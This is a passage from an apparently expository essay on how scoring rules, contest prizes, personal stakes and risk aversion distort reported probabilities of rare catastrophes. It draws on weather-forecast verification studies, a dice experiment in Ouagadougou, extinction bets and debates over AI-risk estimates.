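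Lerch and colleagues show the effect in a simulation. They drew 10,000 values of a quantity with a standard deviation of 1. A signal accounted for a third of the variance and noise for the rest. The "perfect" forecaster sees the signal and uses it correctly. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run distribution. The "extremist" sees the signal too but deliberately adds 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives their average penalties, first over all cases and then over only the largest 5% of outcomes. The ranked probability score is the continuous one described earlier, and its last column uses a proper version that emphasizes high thresholds.

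| Forecaster | Squared error, all | Squared error, top 5% | Ranked probability score, all | Ranked probability score, top 5% | Threshold-weighted score, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

Over all cases, the extremist's squared error is about ten times the perfect forecaster's. Over the top 5%, the extremist scores better on both measures. The threshold-weighted score also concentrates on high values, but it ranks the perfect forecaster first because it includes the many occasions when the extremist predicted something extreme and nothing extreme happened.

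The distortion shrinks as the quantity becomes more predictable. When Lerch and colleagues made the signal strong enough, the perfect forecaster scored best even on the restricted measure, because adding 2.5 to a forecast that is already nearly right makes it worse in every case, including the extreme ones. So the dilemma is most serious for events like earthquakes and recessions, which even the best forecasters can barely predict.

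They found the same thing in real data when they compared four statistical models that forecast US growth and inflation one and four quarters ahead, from the first quarter of 1985 to the second quarter of 2011. Over the whole period, a flexible model whose parameters could drift over time beat the simplest model on both variables, at both horizons and under both scoring rules. They then kept only the worst tenth or so of quarters, those with growth below 0.1% or inflation above 0.98%. In those quarters the simplest model beat the flexible one in all eight comparisons. For growth four quarters ahead, the flexible model had a lower logarithmic penalty overall (1.019 against 1.120) but a much higher one in the bad quarters (3.323 against 2.010).

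In the restricted data, all four models appeared to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, which makes no sense as a measure of skill. The simplest model's ranked probability score was 0.157 at the longer horizon and 0.214 at the shorter one. When Lerch and colleagues instead applied a threshold-weighted score to every quarter, the flexible model again scored best in most cases, and nearer quarters were again easier to forecast.

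People who correctly predict one disaster may be worse forecasters than average. Denrell and Fang, cited by Lerch and colleagues, found that forecasters in the *Wall Street Journal*'s economic survey who did well on extreme outcomes tended to do badly overall. This is a correlation within one survey, and some people who foresee a crash do know something. But one correct prediction of a rare event is weak evidence of skill, because someone who predicts a crash every year will eventually be right.

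The opposite bias appears when evaluators look only at the time before a catastrophe. If the score counts only when the event doesn't happen, w is zero and the best report is 0%. A forecaster is in roughly this position when their employer reviews their record every year and they expect that, if the catastrophe comes, they will have changed jobs or stopped caring about their score.

Even a proper score can mislead an evaluator in a short record, though for a different reason. Lerch and colleagues simulated samples of 100 observations from a distribution with a heavy upper tail and compared two forecasts, one of which correctly gave extremes more probability. As they moved the score's weight to higher and higher thresholds, their tests stopped favouring the better forecast and increasingly favoured the worse one. When no observation falls in the weighted region, the forecast that gave that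 region less probability scores better. Forecasters still have no incentive to misreport, but the evaluator has too little data to tell the two forecasts apart.

Lerch and colleagues mainly advise scoring every forecast. If that is impractical, an evaluator can select cases by what was forecast instead of what happened, but it matters whose forecasts are used. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) gives the example of a weather agency that relies on system A and wants to know whether system B is better at forecasting heavy rain. If the agency assesses only the hours with at least 20 mm of actual rain, the hours for which either system forecast that much, or the hours that meet either condition, B can gain by misreporting. If the agency assesses only the hours for which A forecast at least 20 mm, B can't influence the selection and gains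 nothing by misreporting.

### Cautious point forecasts and cautious probabilities

Lopsided costs should push one kind of forecast upwards, which may be why shading a probability seems prudent. Suppose an engineer has to give a single number for next year's peak river level, and each metre too low costs ten times as much as each metre too high. The engineer's beliefs follow a bell curve centred on 3 metres with a standard deviation of half a metre.

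The best number is about 3.67 metres, well above 3. Raising the number slightly reduces the penalty by 10 units per metre if the river goes higher and increases it by 1 unit per metre if it doesn't, so the engineer should keep raising it until the chance of a higher river has fallen to 1 in 11, which is the 91st percentile of the engineer's beliefs. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart and Loveday, 2026) describes the general case, in which the penalty is α for a miss and 1 − α for a false alarm. The best single number is then the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a probability α of not exceeding. Reporting it is honest as long as everyone understands that it is a cautious number and not a best guess.

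Now apply the same costs to a probability. Let the penalty be 10(1 − r) if the catastrophe happens and r if it doesn't. The forecaster expects

$$10p(1-r) + (1-p)r = 10p + r(1 - 11p)$$

This is a straight line in r, so the best report is always at one end. The best report is 0% if p is below 1/11, where the line slopes upwards, and 100% if p is above 1/11, where it slopes downwards. For example, a forecaster who believes 5% expects a penalty of 0.5 for reporting 0%, 0.52 for reporting 5%, 0.59 for reporting 20% and 0.95 for reporting 100%.

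So a tenfold penalty for missing the catastrophe leads this forecaster to report a 0% chance of it. This happens because the engineer's logic still applies, but to an outcome with only two possible values, 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives the catastrophe a 5% chance puts 95% of their probability on 0, so the 91st percentile of that distribution is 0. The sponsor would have to raise the weight above 19 to move the report upwards, and the best report would then jump straight to 100%.

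With the same outcome weight of 10, a forecaster whose credence is 5% does best to report 34% under the Brier or logarithmic rule, but 0% under the linear one. The intuition that a forecast should be shaded upwards "because misses are worse" is right for river levels. For a probability, the right adjustment depends on the penalty, and the linear penalty, one of the simplest, here lowers the report instead of raising it.

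The linear penalty is a good way to get a yes-or-no warning from someone, since the answer shows whether their credence exceeds 1/11, but it is a mistake to read that answer as a probability.

### Prizes for the best score

In contests that reward only the top scorers, a higher expected score doesn't always bring a higher expected reward, as the basketball contest showed. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can avoid this problem if it picks its winner from the reports and outcomes without using chance. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose from infinitely many reports. Some different reports must therefore lead to the same results, so the forecaster can't always strictly prefer the honest one.

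One proposal is a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. The organiser has to turn the scores into chances that add up to 1, and the obvious way is to divide each person's score by the total. Witkowski and colleagues point out that this rewards misreporting, because the total differs between outcomes and so acts as an unintended outcome weight. Forecasters then shift their reports towards the less likely outcome.

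The effect can be large. Suppose ten people forecast our catastrophe, and each gets a positive score of 1 minus their Brier penalty. Nine of them report 5%. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, those nine score 0.9975 each, for a total of about 9. If it does, they score 0.0975 each, for a total of about 0.9, so an extra point adds much more to a forecaster's share of the total after a catastrophe. The tenth person also believes 5%. Reporting 5% gives them a 10% chance of the prize, but reporting about 23% gives them their best chance, about 10.7%. The same arithmetic applies if the organiser divides a fixed pot of money in proportion to scores.

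The lottery that Witkowski and colleagues recommend avoids this by subtracting the others' average score from each forecaster's own, as in Kilgour and Gerchak's payment scheme. For many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues run one such lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the probability that the best forecaster wins approaches 1.

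Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that having many questions is not enough to make an ordinary contest honest, though many people assume it is because luck averages out. A contest might consist of many coin flips, each with a coin biased 90% towards one side. One forecaster knows which side, while the others know nothing and report 50% every time. The person with the lowest total Brier penalty wins.

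The uninformed forecasters receive a penalty of 0.25 on every flip. If the informed forecaster honestly reports 90%, their penalty is 0.01 when the likelier side comes up and 0.81 when it doesn't, so they win if fewer than 30% of the flips land on the less likely side. If they report 70%, the penalties are 0.09 and 0.49, and they win if fewer than 40% do. Reporting 70% raises their expected penalty per flip from 0.09 to 0.13, but that is still well below 0.25, and they are less likely to lose. Monroe and colleagues prove that with 32 or more flips, the informed forecaster does better at 70% than at any report very close to 90%, if the others stay near 50%.

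Forecasters who are behind have the opposite incentive. They need luck, and extreme reports make their scores more variable. In the smallest version of the contest, there is one event and two forecasters, only one of whom knows that the event has a 5% chance. In equilibrium, the informed forecaster reports 0% and the uninformed one picks 0% or 100% at random. The informed forecaster wins 72.5% of the time, but neither forecaster reports an honest belief.

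Monroe and colleagues also prove that two competing forecasters will be nearly honest if each is unsure what the other will report and neither expects to be far ahead. They doubt that this carries over to a larger group of strong forecasters, because each must then beat the best of the others, which again favours exaggeration. They suggest that contests show less on their leaderboards, so that fewer people know they are far ahead or behind.

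In all of these contests, the direction of the misreport depends on the rivals' forecasts and who is ahead, not on how harmful the event is. A published forecast that won a prize for rank may therefore be too high or too low, and a reader can't tell which from the subject of the question.

### The wet bias in US rain forecasts

Weather forecasters are easy to check for shading because they publish probabilities every day and the outcome is soon known. According to a popular story, television forecasters exaggerate the chance of rain because viewers complain about unexpected showers but not about unexpected sunshine. If so, the complaints act as an outcome weight greater than 1.

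Most of the measured evidence comes from Bickel and Kim's *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (2008), which covers 169,163 forecasts by the Weather Channel, a US broadcaster and website, for 42 locations over 14 months from November 2004. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain or snow for the same day, rain or snow fell only 5.5% of the time. Across all same-day forecasts, the average probability was 23.2% and the actual frequency was 18.0%. The gap was 8.6 percentage points from April to September and 2.9 points in the rest of the year.

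Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, followed this up with almost 13 million forecasts for 734 US weather stations, from November 2008 to October 2010. They added the government's National Weather Service and a private company, CustomWeather. They didn't collect same-day forecasts, so the closest comparison is one day ahead. The last column of the table gives skill scores based on the Brier penalty, with the average frequency as the reference forecast.

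| One-day-ahead forecasts | Average forecast | Actual frequency | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather Channel, 2004–06 | 24.5% | 21.2% | 32% |
| Weather Channel, October–March, 2008–10 | 24.8% | 21.6% | 42% |
| Weather Channel, April–September, 2008–10 | 22.5% | 21.8% | 33% |
| Weather Service, October–March, 2008–10 | 20.1% | 21.8% | 47% |
| Weather Service, April–September, 2008–10 | 18.9% | 22.0% | 36% |

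The Weather Channel still overstated the chance of rain one day ahead, though only slightly in the warmer months. It understated the chance three to seven days ahead, and the average over all its forecasts was about one percentage point too low. When it gave a 70% chance in the warmer months, it rained 84% of the time. CustomWeather's average forecast was too low at every lead time and in both halves of the year.

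The Weather Service's probabilities of rain look too low, partly because of how it displays its forecasts. Its website didn't show probabilities of 0% and usually didn't show 10% either, and Bickel and colleagues counted every missing number as 0%. That seems a fair reading of what the public saw, but it means the table can't show whether the forecasters themselves underestimated the chance of rain. The comparison of skill also slightly favours the Weather Service in the western states, where its forecasts covered a period that began sooner. In the Northeast, where the periods matched, it still did better.

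The bias in the Weather Channel's low same-day forecasts in 2004–06 was real and large, but it is much less certain that complaints explain it. Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with a meteorologist at the channel, don't mention complaints. They suggest that the bias may come from the channel's software. Forecasters edited the description of the weather rather than the probabilities, for example changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then found the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. The program treated anything up to 29% as a dry forecast and seems to have treated all such probabilities as nearly interchangeable.

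The outcome-weight formula gives another reason to doubt the popular story. To turn a credence of 5.5% into a report of 20%, the channel would have needed a weight of about 4.3. With the same weight, it would have reported 50% whenever it believed 19%, so rain should have followed only about a fifth of its 50% forecasts. But Bickel and Kim found that the same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated. A constant outcome weight can't produce a large bias at 20% and none at 50%, while software that mishandles low probabilities easily could. The calibration data can't rule out that viewers complain only when the forecast sounded dry, which would give a forecaster a reason to raise only the low numbers.

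There is better evidence that the channel was thinking of its audience when it avoided forecasts of 50%. According to Bickel and colleagues, it did this on purpose because it believed people would take 50% to mean that the forecaster didn't know. In most of the US, a 50% forecast is quite informative, because it is more than twice the usual chance of rain. In the 2004–06 data, the channel's forecasts for eight days ahead gave a 60% chance 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times.

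The scores used to evaluate weather models are a more recent source of wet and dry biases. Taggart and Loveday examine SEEPS, a widely used score for rainfall forecasts from both traditional and machine-learning models. SEEPS is one of the "equitable" scores, which give every constant forecast the same expected result, so that a forecaster in a desert can't do well by forecasting "dry" every day.

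For a plain forecast of "rain" or "dry", this requires a penalty for missed rain proportional to how often it is dry, and a penalty for false alarms proportional to how often it rains. A forecaster then does best by forecasting rain whenever its probability is above the local average. That means saying "rain" at a 15% chance in a town where it rains on 10% of days, but "dry" at a 50% chance in a town where it rains on 60% of days. In Taggart and Loveday's experiments, SEEPS favoured much wetter forecasts in dry climates and much drier ones in wet climates, even when the forecaster's beliefs were identical. Anyone who tunes a model to do well on this score may unintentionally build in this bias.

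## When the forecaster personally gains or loses from the event

A forecaster's own finances can give one outcome more weight than another, even when the sponsor uses an ordinary proper scoring rule. Suppose the forecast is about a catastrophe that would destroy most of the forecaster's savings. Money earned from the forecast would matter far more to them if the catastrophe happened, and they can earn more in that case by reporting a higher probability.

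Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler analysed this problem in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999). Their *no-stakes condition* requires that the forecaster has nothing to gain or lose from the event apart from the payment for the forecast. A flood expert with a house by the river doesn't meet this condition, and almost nobody does when the event is a global catastrophe.

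A personal stake alone does not give the forecaster a reason to misreport. If the forecaster is risk-neutral, meaning every dollar is worth the same to them however rich or poor they are, a personal loss cancels out when they compare reports, like any other loss L, and the honest report is still best.

Most people care more about an extra dollar when they are poor. Economists represent this with a utility function u(W) that rises more and more slowly as wealth W grows. Its slope, u′(W), is the marginal utility, or how much one more dollar is worth. A person with such a utility function is risk-averse. If they also have a stake in the event, they have a reason to *hedge*, which means choosing a report so that the score pays more in the outcome where they are otherwise worse off.

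### How far hedging moves the report

Let W₁ be the forecaster's wealth if the event happens and W₀ their wealth if it doesn't. The sponsor deducts k dollars for each point of penalty, so the forecaster's expected utility is

$$p\,u\big(W_1 - kS(r,1)\big) + (1-p)\,u\big(W_0 - kS(r,0)\big)$$

If k is small, each deduction lowers utility by roughly its size times the marginal utility in that outcome. The forecaster therefore wants to minimise

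$$p\,u'(W_1)\,S(r,1) + (1-p)\,u'(W_0)\,S(r,0)$$

This is the expected penalty under an outcome weight of u′(W₁)/u′(W₀). As before, the weight multiplies the odds:

$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{u'(W_1)}{u'(W_0)}$$

Suppose the forecaster has logarithmic utility, u(W) = ln W, so the marginal utility of wealth is 1/W. If their wealth would be 10 after the catastrophe and 100 otherwise, a dollar is worth ten times as much to them after the catastrophe, which gives that outcome a weight of 10. With a credence of 5%, they do best to report about 34%, as they would if a sponsor had multiplied the penalty by ten when the catastrophe happens.

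This hedge costs the forecaster money on average, as insurance does. Under the Brier rule, moving from 5% to 34% improves their score by about 0.47 points if the catastrophe happens and worsens it by about 0.12 if it doesn't. Given their actual credence of 5%, they expect to lose 0.087 points. They accept this loss because the gain comes when they most need the money.

The odds formula is also exact for larger payments if one measures marginal utility after the forecaster is paid. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, derive it for forecasters without a stake, and Armantier and Treich give the version for forecasters with a stake. A large payment makes the forecaster less poor after the catastrophe, which weakens the motive to hedge. If the sponsor pays 10 for a perfect Brier score and proportionally less for worse ones, the best report in the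 example falls from 34% to about 28%.

The shift depends on what a dollar is worth to the forecaster in each outcome, so the event's harm matters only if it changes that value. A disaster in another country might kill a million people and horrify the forecaster without changing what a dollar is worth to them. Their weight is then 1, and they should report 5%. Someone who would be ten times richer if the event happened, perhaps because they own a firm that rebuilds damaged cities, has a weight of 0.1 and does best to report about 0.5%. A reader who knows only that the event is terrible can't tell whether a hedger has raised or lowered the reported probability.

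Hedging outside the forecast can hide the forecaster's belief completely. Suppose our forecaster can buy insurance against the catastrophe at 10 cents for each dollar of cover. With a credence of 5% and wealth of 10 after the catastrophe or 100 otherwise, they buy about 39 of cover, which leaves them with about 45 after the catastrophe and 96 otherwise. A dollar is now worth only 2.1 times as much after the catastrophe as it is otherwise, and the best report is 10%. This matches the insurer's price because people buy cover until one more dollar of it is no longer worth its price, and at that point the odds formula gives the same price. Anyone with the same wealth and a credence above about 1.1% would also report 10%, as long as they could buy all the cover they wanted. Armantier and Treich prove a similar result for a forecaster who can bet a limited sum on the event, where the best report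 is the same over a range of beliefs.

### Scores that nobody can collect

All this assumes that someone will still pay the forecaster after the catastrophe. If the catastrophe is human extinction, a good score in that outcome is worthless to the forecaster, so the outcome weight is zero and the best report is 0%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes the logarithmic rule's infinite penalty for reporting 0% on an event that happens, but that penalty would not deter the forecaster, because nobody would be alive to receive it.

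One reader of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a 2022 forum post, quoted a Metaculus user's advice on forecasting whether humanity will die out by 2100. The user wrote that the best strategy is to give the lowest possible probability, because forecasters will get the points if humanity survives and otherwise nobody will care. The user called this a "pseudo humorous comment", but the reader thought some forecasters took such remarks quite seriously.

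Others replied that the reward for doing this is tiny. One of them put the chance that Metaculus still exists in 2100 at 6%, the chance that the user is still alive at 1%, and the chance that a living user would still care about the points at 15%. Their product is about one in ten thousand, so even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh the reward. This seems right for 2100, though it also means that the score gives forecasters almost no reason to be careful. One reply conceded that the bad incentive may matter more for questions with nearer deadlines. Even then, it is weak for small risks, because under the Brier rule a forecaster who says 0% instead of 5% gains only 0.0025 points if humanity survives.

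If a catastrophe short of extinction would leave the forecaster poorer, that raises their best report, while the risk that the sponsor couldn't pay lowers it. Suppose a dollar would be worth ten times as much to the forecaster after the catastrophe, but there is only a one in ten chance that the sponsor would still be able to pay. The outcome weight is then 1, and the forecaster does best by reporting the probability they actually believe. Their best report would be higher than that if the sponsor were more reliable, and lower if the sponsor were less reliable.

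The same problem can distort prices on questions that are only loosely connected to extinction. In the toy model of *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, an event has a 50% chance of happening, and if it doesn't happen, there is a one in three chance that money stops mattering. A trader should then pay up to 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens. Anyone who reads the market price as a probability will overestimate the event's probability by ten percentage points.

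The date of payment can also create an outcome weight, even for a risk-neutral forecaster. A question about a catastrophe in the next ten years resolves "yes" as soon as the catastrophe happens, but resolves "no" only after the full ten years. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that people who prefer earlier rewards do best by reporting too high a probability. Suppose a forecaster spreads their 5% probability evenly over the ten years and values a dollar now as much as 1.10 dollars a year from now. The weight is about 1.6 and the best report is about 8%. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence in data from a Metaculus tournament that forecasters respond to this incentive. They conclude that existing forecasts of wars, eruptions and similar events probably overstate the chance that the event comes early.

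### Bets paid in advance

Payments after extinction are worthless, so one way to bet on extinction is to pay beforehand. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the danger of AI destroying humanity, made such a bet in January 2017 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky 100 dollars immediately. Yudkowsky owes him 200 dollars, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that isn't aligned with human values has ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world doesn't count as ended if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface on that date.

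Each side can therefore enjoy winning. If Yudkowsky is right, he never has to repay the 100 dollars he received. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan adds that he would have given the same odds on the world ending for any reason, since he couldn't collect his winnings if it ended.

But paying in advance turns the bet into a loan, so the odds don't directly reveal what either of them believes. Doubling your money in 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year, and Caplan describes the bet as mainly a wager that real interest rates will stay below that figure. The lowest credence at which Yudkowsky could expect to profit depends on the real interest rate i at which he could otherwise borrow or save:

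$$p = 1 - \frac{(1+i)^{13}}{2}$$

With an interest rate of zero, Yudkowsky needs a credence of at least 50% that the world will end to break even on the bet. At 2%, he needs about 35%, at 4% about 17%, and at 5.5% almost zero. These figures also assume that he values money linearly and made the bet for the money. The terms of the bet required Caplan to mention that Yudkowsky strongly prefers the world not to end and was trying to exploit Caplan's unbroken record of winning bets. Someone who bets partly as a joke or for publicity doesn't need the bet to be profitable.

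Caplan made a similar but more informative bet with Greg Colbourn in 2026, described in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026). Caplan paid 250 dollars and will get back 500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. Because that is less than four years away, the implied return is at least 19% a year. If Colbourn could borrow at a real rate of 4%, he would expect a profit only if he put the probability of the world ending before 2030 above 40%.

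Caplan also argues that people who really expected AI to end the world would borrow heavily and enjoy their final years, and says he has never met one who claims to be doing so. This is weak evidence about what they believe. Someone who puts the chance at 5% expects to have to repay the loan 95% of the time. Someone who puts it at 60% might still refuse to borrow heavily out of risk aversion, because after spending the money they would face a 40% chance of being poor when the debt came due, and each dollar they repaid would then hurt more than a dollar does now.

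### The pull towards 50% without a stake

A risk-averse forecaster may misreport even when they have no stake in the event, because their score still depends on the outcome. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* describes an investor who pays an analyst 100 × (1 − Brier penalty) for forecasting whether a project will succeed. The analyst believes the probability of success is 75%. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 50% pays 75 either way, and a sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers that certain payment to the uncertain one from an honest report.

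A report somewhere in between is better still. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that, under the standard proper rules, a risk-averse forecaster's best report for a yes-or-no event always lies between their credence and 50%, and gets closer to 50% as risk aversion increases. An analyst with logarithmic utility and no other money would report about 66%, which pays about 88 if the project succeeds and 57 if it fails.

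For a rare catastrophe, this pull raises the reported probability. Under the same rule, a forecaster with a credence of 5%, logarithmic utility and no money except the payment would report about 15%. If they also had $1,000 in savings that the catastrophe would not affect, they would report about 5.4%, because a payment of up to $100 would hardly change how much they needed another dollar. This pull is therefore large only when the payment is large compared with the forecaster's other wealth, whereas a stake in the event can have a large effect however small the payment is.

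### The experiment in Ouagadougou

Armantier and Treich tested these predictions in June 2009 in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. They chose the city partly because a favourable exchange rate let them offer large rewards. Their 301 subjects were current or former university students, and each took part in one of seven treatments.

The subjects saw 30 events based on rolls of two ten-sided dice, with probabilities from 3% to 90%. For each event they picked one of 149 pairs of payments, which Armantier and Treich had calculated from a quadratic rule that turns the Brier rule into a reward. Picking a pair amounted to reporting a probability, though the instructions didn't mention probabilities. For example, the pair for a 20% report paid 1,440 CFA francs if the event happened and 3,840 if it didn't. The maximum payment was 4,000 francs, about 9 dollars. At the end, the experimenter chose one event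 at random, rolled the dice and paid everyone for their choice on that event.

Two of the treatments gave subjects a stake in the event by paying them a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if it happened. Since the bonus made subjects richer in that outcome, the theory predicted they would report lower probabilities. Two others gave subjects 2,000 francs that they could bet on the event, and a winning bet returned two or four times the amount bet. The other three treatments had no stake and varied only the size of the payments.

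Armantier and Treich fitted a curve to the answers in each treatment. The table shows the curves' estimates for the simplest dice events, including the crossing point, the probability at which people's reports switch from too high to too low.

| Treatment | Report for a 5% event | Report for a 90% event | Crossing point | Predicted crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payments | 13% | 84% | 48% | 50% |
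| Payments ten times larger | 35% | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| Imaginary payments, flat fee | 7% | 88% | 50% | no prediction |
| Bonus of 2,000 francs | 15% | 79% | 43% | 25% |
| Bonus of 8,000 francs | 18% | 74% | 39% | none |
| Bets returning double | 21% | 78% | 49% | 50% |
| Bets returning four times the stake | 19% | 73% | 40% | 25% |

The predicted crossing point is where a subject would receive the same total whether or not the event happened, and so would have nothing to hedge. With the small bonus, this is at 25%. With the large bonus, subjects were always at least as well off if the event happened, so in theory risk-averse people should understate every probability.

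The bonuses lowered reports, but by much less than the theory predicted, and mainly for likely events. The crossing point moved to 43% and 39% under the two bonuses, whereas the theory predicted 25% and no crossing point, respectively. At a true probability of 5%, Armantier and Treich found no reliable difference between reports under either bonus and those under ordinary payments. Subjects who could bet also hedged only partly. They bet more on likelier events and reported lower probabilities for them, but their reports were never as flat as the theory predicted.

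The experiment offers modest support for the theory as it applies to a forecaster worried about a rare catastrophe. The shift was in the predicted direction overall, but the experiment found no clear effect for unlikely events, and it tested a gain from the event instead of a loss. Subjects could also, in principle, calculate the true probabilities. As Armantier and Treich point out, stakes outside the laboratory may be far larger than 8,000 francs, so the effect there could be stronger.

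The experiment gives clearer evidence of the pull towards 50%. Multiplying the payments by ten raised the average report for a 5% event from 13% to 35%. The maximum payment in that treatment was slightly more than a graduate's typical monthly starting salary. Risk aversion can't be the whole explanation, because the pull was also stronger when the same probabilities were harder to work out, for example from the sum of the two dice. Under standard expected-utility theory, this difficulty should have made no difference.

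### Remedies

The most common remedy in laboratories is to pay less. The statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that one can ignore the curve in a person's utility function if the payments are small enough. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, showed that the forecaster's other wealth must also be independent of the event, which is why the forecaster in the derivation above reported 34% even with tiny payments. Armantier and Treich prove that even when the forecaster has no stake in the event, smaller payments can increase the pull towards 50% for some utility functions, although the results in Ouagadougou suggest that their own subjects would have been more accurate if paid less.

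Another method is to pay in lottery tickets, so that the score determines the forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize. Because the forecaster either wins the prize or doesn't, expected utility is linear in the chance of winning, and a forecaster with no stake does best to be honest, however risk-averse they are. With a stake, honesty is again no longer the best strategy, because the prize is worth more to someone who has just lost their savings. For a forecaster with logarithmic utility and wealth of 10 after the catastrophe or 100 otherwise, a prize of 10 adds about seven times as much utility after the catastrophe, and the best report is about 28%. Armantier and Treich note that lottery tickets would still work if the stake were also in tickets, which a sponsor can arrange in a laboratory but not for a flood. Even without a stake, the evidence that lotteries make people behave as if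 they were risk-neutral is mixed, according to Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller.

A sponsor can correct for the forecaster's stake by adjusting the payments, but only if the sponsor knows both the stake and the forecaster's utility function. In the example with wealth of 10 and 100, paying a tenth as much per point after the catastrophe cancels the weight of ten and makes 5% the best report again. Armantier and Treich cite a proof by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra that, if the experimenter can't observe the stake, no method based on how people trade money between outcomes can recover their beliefs without bias. This holds even when the experimenter knows the utility function and can run several experiments.

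A payment rule that encourages honest forecasts at every degree of risk aversion reveals very little about the forecaster's probability. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* shows that, apart from reports of complete certainty, the payment under such a rule either doesn't depend on the report or is one fixed amount if the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens and a smaller fixed amount if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes a catastrophe has a 5% probability, the sponsor would learn only that the forecaster thinks it is less likely than not.

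Payments that don't depend on the event remove the reason to hedge. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose reciprocal scoring, in which two teams of skilled forecasters each try to predict the other team's median forecast. The organiser can pay them within days, so the method also works for forecasts of extinction. Its weakness is that forecasters do best by reporting what they expect the other team to say. Karger and colleagues argue that, under suitable rules against collusion and lazy guessing, these reports will be forecasters' honest best estimates of the event's probability. But if each team expects the other to exaggerate, both have a reason to do the same.

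The simplest option is not to pay for accuracy. In Ouagadougou, the subjects with imaginary payments reported about 7% for a 5% event, closer to the truth than any of the paid groups, but their answers were noisier. On the ten simplest events, they put neighbouring probabilities in the wrong order 1.7 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for subjects with ordinary payments. Averaging many people's forecasts removes most of the random error but not a shared bias. A survey of many experts about a catastrophe that would ruin them all may therefore be more accurate without prizes, provided the experts care enough to think about the question.

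## When the forecaster has a range of probabilities and not one

People who think about an unprecedented catastrophe often have no single number in mind. They might think the risk is probably tiny but be unable to rule out 10%. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that scoring rules give such a forecaster a reason to report a high number. This is one of several reasons they offer for thinking that published estimates of extinction risk from AI may be inflated. The argument goes:

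1. Scores punish underestimates of rare events far more than overestimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who reports 0% for something that then happens can never recover, while a habit of overstating tiny risks costs so little that a track record would hardly show it.
2. No forecaster has a precise estimate of the risk from AI, only a range.
3. Given these lopsided penalties, the rational choice is the higher end of the range.

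In a footnote to the conclusion, Narayanan and Kapoor make a different point, that the definition of a proper scoring rule assumes the forecaster's true belief is a single value. If it is a wide range, they write, the forecaster has an incentive to report the mean of their distribution, although "true belief" in the ordinary sense might be closer to the median. But the mean is not the higher end of the range, and it can lie below the median. They are right about the incentive, as long as the forecaster can say how likely each value in the range is.

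### What the score rewards

Suppose a forecaster thinks the probability of the catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. As with the forecaster who doubted a model's 5%, only the mean of the possible values matters for the expected penalty. The mean here is about 3.4%, which is 34 times the median and a third of the top value. The table gives the extra expected penalty for reporting each of these numbers.

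| Report | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (median) | 0.0011 | 0.086 |
| 3.4% (mean) | 0 | 0 |
| 10% (top) | 0.0044 | 0.032 |

The logarithmic rule penalizes the low report more than the high one. A forecaster who had to choose between 0.1% and 10% should choose 10% under that rule and 0.1% under the Brier rule. But a forecaster who can report any number should report 3.4% under both. The calculation already includes the large penalty for a low report when the catastrophe happens and the small probability of incurring it.

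Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase "higher end" is easier to understand on a logarithmic scale, where 3.4% is more than four-fifths of the way from 0.01% to 10%. But the mean is high on that scale because one of the three values is much larger than the others, not because the penalties are lopsided. If the three values were 1%, 9% and 10%, the best report would be their mean of 6.7%, which is below the median of 9%, even though the same rules would still penalize underestimates severely.

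Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that forecasters respond to these incentives when a question won't resolve for decades. If they don't, the score can't explain their high estimates.

### Why the mean is the probability

The 3.4% forecast is an average over the three possible levels of risk, not a cautious adjustment to a "real" estimate of 0.1%. If there were 30,000 planets, with 10,000 at each level, the catastrophe would on average strike one planet in the lowest group, 10 in the middle group and 1,000 in the highest. That makes 1,011 out of 30,000, or about 3.4%. A person who doesn't know which group their planet is in should therefore give the catastrophe a probability of 3.4%.

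Using the median leads to bad decisions about precautions. If a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100, it is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 1%. The median is below that, so someone who acts on it won't take the precaution, even though their expected loss without it is about 3.4, averaged over the three possibilities.

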